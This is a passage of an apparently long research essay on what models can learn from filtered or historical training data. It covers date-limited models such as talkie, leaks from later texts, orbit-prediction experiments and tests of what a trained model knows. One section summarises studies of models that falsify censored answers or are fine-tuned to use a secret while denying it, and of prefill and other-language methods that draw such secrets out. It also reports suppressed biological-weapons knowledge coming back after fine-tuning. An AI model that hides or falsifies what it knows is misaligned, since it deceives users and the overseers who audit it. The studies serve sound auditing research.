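A model trained on a filtered science corpus would therefore probably learn broad human tendencies that affect many of the documents, but not most customs or individual details. For a developer deciding what else to remove, the p-values, acknowledgements and author lists that appear in nearly every paper may matter more than one paper's mention of a keeper losing their temper.

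## Whether models trained on old texts reach later discoveries

Experimenters can also keep a conclusion out of a model's training data by using only texts written before anyone had reached it. Filtering by date leaves fewer doubtful cases than filtering modern documents by subject, because most books have a printed date. If the old texts contain the premises of a later discovery, the model only has to reason from them to the discovery, and the experimenters know this is possible because a person once did it.

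### The 1911 challenge

In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed training an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and testing whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he would consider a system that passed to be artificial general intelligence.

By 1911 most of the premises of general relativity were in print. Special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905, allows no influence to travel faster than light, but Newton's gravity acts instantly at any distance, so physicists had two successful theories that contradicted each other. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts. Einstein published his starting idea, that a person in a closed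 lift can't tell gravity from acceleration, in 1907, so a training cutoff of 1906 would make the test much harder.

These premises allow more than one theory. Gunnar Nordström, a Finnish physicist, soon devised another theory of gravity that agreed with special relativity, but it gave the wrong orbit for Mercury and predicted that light would pass the Sun without bending. A model could reject it on the evidence from Mercury. However, Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) points out that Einstein already knew about Mercury's orbit when he explained it, and that physicists wanted a real prediction, which astronomers tested at the eclipse of 1919. With texts from 1911, a model could at most propose the right theory and give good reasons for it.

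### What historical models have produced

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, tried something similar with Machina Mirabilis, a model he trained only on texts from before 1900. He wanted it to come up with quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity. 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, reports that Hla's prompts described things physicists could already observe, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. Hla also gave the model the thought experiment about the lift.

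Hla's model usually failed, and mostly imitated the phrasing of its old texts. Its most interesting answer was that light breaks up into a large number of independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's 1905 proposal that light comes in separate packets. This is weak evidence of discovery. Newton had described light as particles, so old books contained a similar idea, and a reader who knows the right answer can easily pick out the one phrase that resembles it. The prompt also gave the model the lift thought experiment, which was a very large hint, since Einstein called the idea behind it the happiest thought of his life.

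Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a larger model in *Introducing talkie*, with 13 billion parameters and trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They planned to release a more capable model in the summer of 2026, at the level of OpenAI's GPT-3, but no larger model appears to have come out. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) reviews existing models with early cutoff dates and mentions none larger than talkie.

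Levine and colleagues tested whether models trained on old texts could learn to program, since nobody had built a digital computer before 1931. They put a few randomly chosen Python functions in the prompt as examples and gave each model 100 attempts at every problem. The models trained on old texts solved far fewer problems than those trained on web text, but improved slowly with size. Every correct answer was either a one-line program, such as one that adds two numbers, or a small change to one of the examples.

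In the best case, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter along the alphabet, and talkie had to write the decoder. It copied the function and changed a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests that it understands inverse functions. It may, but a short function has few signs to change, so a model with many attempts could change the right one by luck.

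They also measured how hard nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events were for talkie to predict, in bits per byte of text. The figure rose for events after 1930, most noticeably for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, did the same with a model of 7.24 billion parameters and their own list of 2,344 events. The result was 1.235 bits per byte for events before the model's 1913 cutoff and 1.604 for later ones. Some of the difference reflects vocabulary rather than a lack of foresight, because a model from 1913 would have trouble predicting the word "Internet" in any sentence.

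### Leaks from the future

Talkie also picked up information that should have been kept out of its training data. When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, it named Franklin Roosevelt and listed several of his New Deal laws. It could hardly have guessed the name of the Agricultural Adjustment Act, though it might have guessed Roosevelt, who was already governor of New York. It also had information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War.

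Levine and colleagues had tried to prevent this with a classifier that looked for short runs of words from later periods and filtered out documents that contained them. In effect, it scored documents for leakage from the future. It missed explicit content, which is the easiest kind to find, so talkie could learn about later periods directly from its training text without having to infer anything.

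Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in their own work to library records, which may date every volume of a series to the year the series began. An early version of their model showed knowledge of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably because the *Journal of the House of Representatives* began in 1789 and its later volumes were treated as eighteenth-century text. The model apparently learned about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 from a series on American mineral resources that began in 1882.

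Dates are even less reliable in old Chinese texts. Liu built a model with a cutoff of 1840, and at first dated each book by the first dynasty named in its opening lines. This put the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the Liang dynasty of the sixth century. After thoroughly cleaning the corpus, Liu searched it for signs of later writing that the cleaning rules had not used. Liu found at least four books from after 1840, and 2,741 notes by a 1924 editor in a single medical classic. Liu's tests on the trained model had not revealed any of this.

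Modern tools can also introduce modern facts. *Introducing talkie* reports that the most accurate software for reading scanned pages sometimes inserts them into the text. To turn talkie into a chat model, its developers had one Claude model grade its answers and another hold conversations with it. The grading gave an earlier version a habit of answering in lists, like a modern website.

The number of leaks a test finds depends on how well the model recalls its training data. Luo and colleagues asked their models about 1,744 events and had another AI model mark the answers. On the lenient marking, which didn't require the right year, the better version of their 1913 model showed knowledge of 20.3% of events before the cutoff and 0.6% of later ones. If it recalled leaked events as often as events before the cutoff, its training data would contain accounts of about 3% of the later events, or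 roughly 35 of them. The true number could be lower, since some answers may be lucky guesses, or higher, since a leaked event probably appears in fewer documents.

Leaks make a success on the 1911 challenge much harder to interpret than a failure. The main equation of general relativity fits on one line, so a single misdated textbook could let a model pass. A failure still counts as evidence, because a leak could only have helped the model. Filtering is harder for the developer of the primate corpus than for any of these researchers, because no library records whether a paper reveals something about human psychology.

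### What the failures show

None of these models has reached a major later discovery, but they are also bad at much easier tasks. Luo and colleagues gave several of them a multiple-choice test of school science, where guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | Cutoff | Parameters | Score in school science | Earlier events recalled, with the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 (Hla) | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 23.9% | 5.6% |
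| 1913 model | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 27.9% | 6.2% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 35.6% | 34.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 51.6% | not tested |

The science scores are for the models before chat training, and the recall figures are for the best chat version of each. Some of the difference from Qwen, a small modern model, comes from the questions' modern wording and subjects. Even so, a model that does no better than guessing at school science won't derive general relativity, whatever its training data contains, so we can't tell from its failure what a strong learner could do with the same books.

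Better historical models are hard to build because the supply of old text is limited and much of it is badly transcribed. With the same computing power, a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions achieved only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions, and simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model as capable as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT in 2022. Nobody will be able to run the 1911 challenge on a model as strong as those of 2026 unless training methods need much less text.

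### Good predictions without a law of gravity

Experimenters can make up for the shortage of old texts by simulating data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 109 million parameters on 10 million sequences of planetary positions, each from a different simulated solar system. Kepler had found the shapes of planetary orbits before Newton explained them with the force of gravity, and the experimenters wanted to know whether a model that learned to predict orbits would also find the force.

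Its predictions were excellent, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. The experimenters then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the Sun's pull on each planet, and used software that searches for a short formula to describe its answers. Newton's formula is

$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them. The software found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and all five were wrong. In one of them, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and had nothing to do with distance. When the experimenters applied the same procedure to a simple predictor that knew the true masses, positions and velocities, it recovered Newton's law every time. They concluded that the model had learned a patchwork of rules of thumb.

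Vafa and colleagues gave three leading chat models of 2025 a planet's path and the force at 10 of its 450 recorded positions, without saying that the numbers were forces. The models' predictions for the other positions were mostly poor, even though they had surely read about Newton's law in training.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) showed that the orbit model failed because of its design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and represented each bin by a separate symbol, so the model had to learn from scratch which bins were close together. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead and added noise to the positions in training, which taught the model to recover from small errors. They also varied how many past positions they gave the model.

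With 100 positions, the model learned to fit an ellipse, as Kepler had. When it could see only two, it learned the force. If **r**ₜ is the planet's position at step *t*, **a**ₜ its acceleration and Δ*t* the time between steps, then

$$\mathbf{r}_{t+1} \approx 2\mathbf{r}_t - \mathbf{r}_{t-1} + \mathbf{a}_t\,\Delta t^2$$

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line. A model given only two positions doesn't have enough of the curve to fit an ellipse, so it has to compute the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. A weighted sum of the model's internal values matched the force with an R² of about 0.999 when the model was given two positions, but only about 0.9 when it was given 100.

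The model that fitted ellipses made better predictions over long periods, so training for accuracy alone would not have favoured Newton's law. Liu and colleagues tried a context length of two positions because they knew Newton's law needs only two. Picking one length out of 100 adds at most 6.6 bits of hindsight, but that small hint changed what the model learned.

A developer who trains a small model on the primate corpus could be misled in the same way, because another design might find a general account of human motives in the same papers where the small model found none. The first result of the orbit study is still mildly reassuring, because a model might predict p-values with a patchwork of rules for different journals and methods. Those rules would be much less useful than a single idea of ambition for predicting what an engineer will do.

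### Whether language models can form new axioms

In *LLMs can't jump*, Tom Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that a language model could not invent general relativity however much computing power it had. The argument is based on a distinction between deduction, induction and abduction, which the freezer example can illustrate. Someone who knows that a freezer uses 1 kilowatt-hour a day, and that a house has one, can deduce that the house will use 11 kilowatt-hours a day instead of 10. Someone who compares many houses with and without freezers can arrive at the 1 kilowatt-hour rule by induction. Someone surprised by a reading of 11 can propose by abduction that there is a freezer in the basement. Abduction can also produce a new rule.

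Zahavy accepts that language models are good at induction and are rapidly mastering deduction. He thinks a modern one could plausibly have derived the consequences of general relativity from Einstein's assumptions. But he argues that it could not have found those assumptions, because there was too little data to suggest them. Experiments had confirmed to one part in a billion that all bodies fall at the same rate, as Newton's theory held. The only known anomaly was Mercury's orbit, which astronomers attributed to an unseen planet they named Vulcan. Einstein found his assumptions by imagining physical situations, and Zahavy thinks an AI system would need a realistic simulation of the physical world to do the same.

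A rough count of bits supports part of this. Recording the unexplained 43 arcseconds to the nearest arcsecond takes about 6 bits, and describing curved spacetime takes many more. A system designed only to find the shortest summary of the observations would keep Newton's theory and add the number as a correction.

However, the contradiction between special relativity and Newton's gravity was also a reason to look for a new theory, and a model could find that contradiction by deduction. It could then invent many possible replacements, reject the inconsistent ones and compare the rest with Mercury's orbit. Zahavy would probably say that inventing the replacements is the hard part. But language models already perform simple abduction. When GPT-3.5 worked out from a set of distances that City 50337 was Paris, it proposed a hidden cause for those distances.

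The results of 2026 also make Zahavy's phrase "structurally incapable" look too strong. In May, an AI system disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. 张 reports that Sendhil Mullainathan, one of the researchers behind the orbit study, called this a real conceptual advance because the system had introduced small new abstractions. Mullainathan added that the system still combined ideas from the existing literature, and that Einstein's discovery was different. The proofs that followed in the autumn were much longer, but they also started from axioms that mathematicians already accepted.

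Sky News Arabia's *هل يحقق الذكاء الاصطناعي اختراقا في الفيزياء؟* reports that an OpenAI model solved 49 of 50 unpublished physics problems, and that some of its disagreements with the experts exposed errors in the experts' solutions. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* reports that researchers at Yale and elsewhere checked 250 answers that physics tests had marked wrong and found only 12 real mistakes in physics. One of the researchers, John Sous, expects AI to do extremely well on any well-defined problem but thinks it is unclear whether it can handle the messier work of modeling something confusing. No AI system appears to have proposed a new fundamental law of nature that experiments then confirmed.

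Zahavy may be right about what models have not yet done, but his argument doesn't show that they can't do it. Either way, it gives the developer of the primate corpus little reassurance. A model can work out that people love their children without new axioms, because the genetics papers already contain natural selection and Hamilton's rule. Noticing that the geneticists who wrote those papers want to be published takes the same kind of abduction as the freezer example.

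### Why physics is a poor guide to customs

If a model passed the 1911 challenge, it would show that a strong learner can get from scattered premises to a general law that nobody had written down. Developers would then have good reason to distrust any low score based on explicit content. But general relativity has few alternatives that are both simple and consistent, and the texts of 1911 contained evidence against some of them. Customs and accidents of history have many equally simple alternatives, so the same model could not have worked out, for example, who would win the American election of 1912.

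Comparing talkie with modern models shows how much knowledge of this sort depends on reading the right texts. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested models on English-language writing from 1831 to 1930. When the models had to pick the most probable words to fill a gap in an old text, talkie was right 39.5% of the time, compared with 10.8% for Qwen 2.5, a modern model with 72 billion parameters. Some of the wrong options were wrong only in style, which favoured talkie, but the style of a period is also a custom. When the models had to write whole answers, commercial models did better than any historical one.

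Historical models also can't show directly what a model could learn about people from science alone. Talkie was trained on newspapers, court cases and books that are full of people, and its chat training drew on etiquette manuals. But researchers could test it on later findings in psychology, which nobody appears to have done systematically. In the early 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers to give a stranger what they believed were electric shocks, and 26 out of 40 continued to the highest setting. Psychiatrists who heard about the design expected about one person in a thousand to go that far. If a larger historical model with cleaner training data predicted the result better than the psychiatrists did, the next step would be to repeat the test with a model trained only on old works on physiology and natural history.

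## Whether testing the trained model gives a firmer limit

A developer who tests a trained model doesn't have to predict from the data what it will learn. The developer can ask the model questions about people, train a small program called a probe to read answers from its internal states, or fine-tune it briefly on facts about people and see how fast it learns. Because these tests measure the model itself, they can detect what it deduced during training as well as what it read. But a good result shows only that the model knows at least that much, and the model may do badly only because the test was poor.

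### Asking questions

Models often fail to answer questions about facts they hold. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 language models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They checked whether each model could supply a fact when given the text that came just before it, then asked about the fact in four ways without that text. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could supply 95 to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning first they couldn't reliably answer questions about 25 to 33%. Reasoning before answering recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that models held but couldn't recall directly.

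The developer of the primate corpus couldn't use the surrounding text in this way, because a corpus without documents about people has no such passages. A wrong answer about embarrassment could therefore mean either that the model knows nothing about embarrassment or that the question didn't bring out what it knows.

Training can also teach a model to withhold what it knows. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied Chinese models that avoid or falsify answers on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. Over ten attempts at each question, one model revealed 26% of the relevant facts. After fine-tuning on examples of honesty unrelated to those subjects, it revealed 73%. The examples couldn't have taught it the facts, so it must have known them already. No method the researchers tried removed all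 the false answers.

### Secrets that no training text stated

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, tested how well questioning and other methods find knowledge that a model has inferred. They fine-tuned models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it:

| Model | What it learned to do | Where the secret came from |
|---|---|---|
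| Secret word | Give hints about a word, such as "gold", without saying it | Inferred from 300 conversations that never contain the word |
| User's gender | Give advice that suits a man, or a woman | Inferred from 500 answers that never state the user's gender |
| Hidden instruction | Follow an instruction written in a simple code | Included in the prompt |

The first two models learned their secrets much as GPT-3.5 learned the identity of City 50337. Separate tests confirmed that all the models could use what they had learned. A smaller language model, acting as an auditor, then tried to guess each secret.

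The best methods made the model continue text that the auditor had started, either the model's own answer or the user's next message. With these, the auditor found the user's gender and the hidden instruction more than 90% of the time. In preliminary trials on gender, where guessing would be right half the time, ten differently worded openings gave success rates from about 45% to 88%. Adding random noise to the model's internal states did little on its own.

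Reading the internal states also helped with gender and the hidden instruction, but less. Cywiński and colleagues point out that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, and then the secret may not appear in its internal states. The internal states helped the auditor more on ordinary questions. The same readings from the original models, before the secret training, gave almost no help, so most of the useful signal came from the secrets.

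All the methods in the main comparison largely failed to reveal the secret word when the auditor asked for it directly, and the model often named a wrong word instead. The researchers then wrote the start of the model's answer themselves and asked for the word in another language, which revealed it far more often. They think training had suppressed the English word "gold" but left the concept intact. A tester who tried only English would have concluded that the model probably had no such secret.

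The auditor also had an advantage over a developer, because the researchers told it what kind of secret to look for. A developer testing for knowledge of people would have to cover the whole subject, and a model trained on primate papers may have inferred facts about people that it has no human terms for.

### Reading the model's internal states

A probe, like the weighted sums that found chess concepts in AlphaZero, can detect knowledge that never appears in the model's answers. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) had three models answer about 1,700 questions 1,000 times each. They trained probes on other questions to tell right answers from wrong ones. The probes found on average 40% more knowledge than the models' own probabilities showed, measured by how often each method ranked a right answer above a wrong one. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right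 answer above every wrong one, although the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts.

However, a probe may learn the answers itself. Suppose the developer describes 1,000 situations to the model, labels each as embarrassing or not, and trains a probe on the model's internal states. The probe could learn from the labels that situations with torn trousers and forgotten names are embarrassing. It would then do well on new situations even if the model knew nothing about embarrassment.

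Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes to identify parts of speech, then gave every word a random label, so that "cat" might always count as a verb, and trained the probes again. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real labels and 92.8% on the random ones. A simpler linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%. The linear probe was worse at memorising arbitrary labels, so its success on the real ones is better evidence about the network.

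The developer should also run the same probe on an untrained network. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) reports that a probe scored about 93% on one language task before the network had any training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a network with random weights from which a simple probe could partly tell positive film reviews from negative ones. If the embarrassment probe did as well on an untrained network as on the developer's model, its score would not be evidence of what the model had learned.

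A probe that beats these controls is good evidence that the model knows the property, but a probe's failure is only weak evidence that it doesn't. *Excess Separability* (2026) explains that when a linear probe fails, this shows only that no weighted sum of the model's activations at the point tested can recover the property. A more complex probe would recover more, but it could also learn more from its own training instead of reading it from the model.

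### Watching how fast the model relearns

If a model already holds knowledge that it isn't using, a little fine-tuning often brings it out. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) compared a model whose knowledge of a subject had been suppressed with one trained on strictly filtered data. The suppressed model caught up with an unfiltered model within 50 training steps, or 13 million tokens of text on the subject. The filtered model needed 350 steps and 92 million tokens.

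The clearest version of this test uses unrelated text. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on general Wikipedia articles, some quickly recovered suppressed knowledge of biological weapons. The models trained on filtered data didn't improve at all, which suggests that they had little hidden knowledge to recover.

Fine-tuning on facts about people is harder to interpret, because the model may be learning them for the first time. Donoway and colleagues note that better accuracy after fine-tuning doesn't show whether the training brought out an existing ability or taught a new one. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) reports that even related text can teach a model some of what the experimenters removed. It also reports that the speed of relearning depends on the format of the training examples, so slow relearning may only mean that the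 developer chose the wrong format.

Using independent facts would partly solve this problem. The developer could fine-tune the model on 100 customs and test it on 900 others that can't be inferred from them. If accuracy on the 900 rose from 54% to 75%, the model must have learned many of them before fine-tuning. This wouldn't work for general tendencies, since a few examples of what people fear could let the model infer a good deal about what else they fear.

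Measurements taken beforehand can also partly predict relearning. In *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026), models whose suppressed knowledge seemed more accessible needed fewer steps to recover it, with a correlation of −0.70. The measure didn't predict which facts would return.

### What a model deduces after the test

Even a perfect test of what a model knows wouldn't cover what it works out later, because its weights may hold the premises of a conclusion it has never drawn.

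*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* shows how much test conditions matter. Models learned two invented facts separately, that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in Showing. When asked to name the birthplace of Russ's spouse immediately, they did no better than chance, but they were usually right when they could write out the steps. They could also answer such questions immediately if both facts appeared in the same prompt. A tester who allowed only immediate answers would have missed what the models could deduce from the separately learned facts by writing out the steps.

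More time helps even with questions that need no deduction. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) found that reasoning let models answer simple factual questions they otherwise almost never got right. One reason is that a model can write down related facts that help it find the answer, although an error in those facts makes a wrong answer more likely. Calderon and colleagues also found that, after reasoning, a model could answer questions about some facts it couldn't supply from the original context. The model may have inferred these facts from others, or the test may have missed them.

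The argument from the demands of the human brain to parental love has five steps, so a model trained on the primate corpus might fail a quick question about parents but answer it correctly after an hour of reasoning. The model would receive no new data in that hour, so the data-processing inequality would still limit what it could know about contingent facts. Its result on the quick test would not limit what it could know.

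A single new document can have a similar effect. Suppose a model was trained on papers reporting that macaques avoid turning their backs on rivals while they eat, but it fails a test question about where people prefer to sit in a restaurant. A user then gives it a seating plan that shows the order in which the tables filled up, with those along the walls first. From the plan and the macaque papers, the model could guess that people dislike having strangers behind them while they eat. The plan contains nothing about strangers, and the model's weights haven't changed since the test.

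### What each measurement is good for

Scoring documents one at a time is more useful for finding leaks than testing the trained model, because it identifies the documents to remove. Talkie's answer about the New Deal revealed a leak but not its source, and Liu's tests on a trained model missed leaks that a search of the texts found. But testing the model can detect leaks that no classifier would flag, such as a preference for cats passed on through lists of numbers.

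A developer choosing between two datasets can train the same small model on each and compare the results. This scores the data by testing a model, and it ranks the datasets fairly well for that model, but the ranking may change for a larger one. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that filters which helped at small scale lost their advantage as computing power grew, until the best choice was not to filter at all. Those experiments measured general performance, but a ranking by knowledge of people could change in the same way.

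A developer has to test the model to know when to stop training. A data score is available before training starts, but it can't show what the model has learned by the halfway point. The developer could test the model at regular intervals and stop if it answered more than 60% of yes-or-no questions about people correctly. A result clearly above that limit is a firm reason to stop, because better questions could only reveal more knowledge.

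A test result needs to be well below the limit, because plain questions can miss some of what a model knows. A model that gets 54% right by knowing some answers and guessing the rest with even odds knows about 8% of them. Honesty training made the censored model reveal 2.8 times as many facts. If plain questions missed as much here, the model would know about 22% of the answers and could get 61% right, which is over the limit.

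### An experiment that could separate the three views

An experiment could measure how much models of different sizes can infer about people from the same human-free data. The closest precedent is *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, which compared models of different sizes trained on filtered data. But it tested them on existing medical knowledge and didn't ask them to predict anything that nobody yet knew.

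For psychology, researchers could prepare several corpora of equal length. One would contain only physics, another would be the primate corpus without its 2,000 papers on human behaviour, and others would include increasing numbers of such papers. The researchers would compute a leakage score for each corpus and train models of different sizes on it, from perhaps 100 million to 100 billion parameters. Every model would get the same short glossary, so that it could understand the questions, and would be tested with several amounts of time to reason.

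The questions would be about experiments on people that nobody had run yet. The researchers would publish the models' predictions before running the experiments, so no corpus could contain the results. They would then plot accuracy against the leakage score, with a separate curve for each model size. The physics models' accuracy would show how much the glossary and sensible guessing contribute.

| View | As models grow on one corpus | Across corpora with different scores |
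|---|---|---|
| Data sets an upper bound | Accuracy rises, then levels off | It levels off lower when the corpus reveals less about people |
| Reasoning carries a model past its data | Accuracy keeps rising with size and time to reason | The largest models do nearly as well on low-scoring corpora as on high-scoring ones |
| A bound holds only for a stated learner | Accuracy passes any limit based on small models' scores | A score predicts accuracy for models like the one that computed it, and rankings change for larger ones |

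Some of the questions should be about arbitrary customs. Under all three views, models should do no better than chance on these if the corpus contains no trace of the customs, so a high score would probably indicate a leak. Questions about tendencies that follow from biology would be more informative. If the largest models answered 85% of them correctly after training on a corpus with a document share of zero, nobody could reasonably treat that share as a limit on what models will know about people.

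A curve that levelled off would be harder to interpret. It could mean that the models had learned everything the corpus reveals about people, or that none could yet take the next step in the reasoning. In the second case, a larger model might suddenly do better, as happened with rule 54. To help tell the two apart, the researchers could give the models a few of the missing intermediate conclusions and see whether accuracy rose again.
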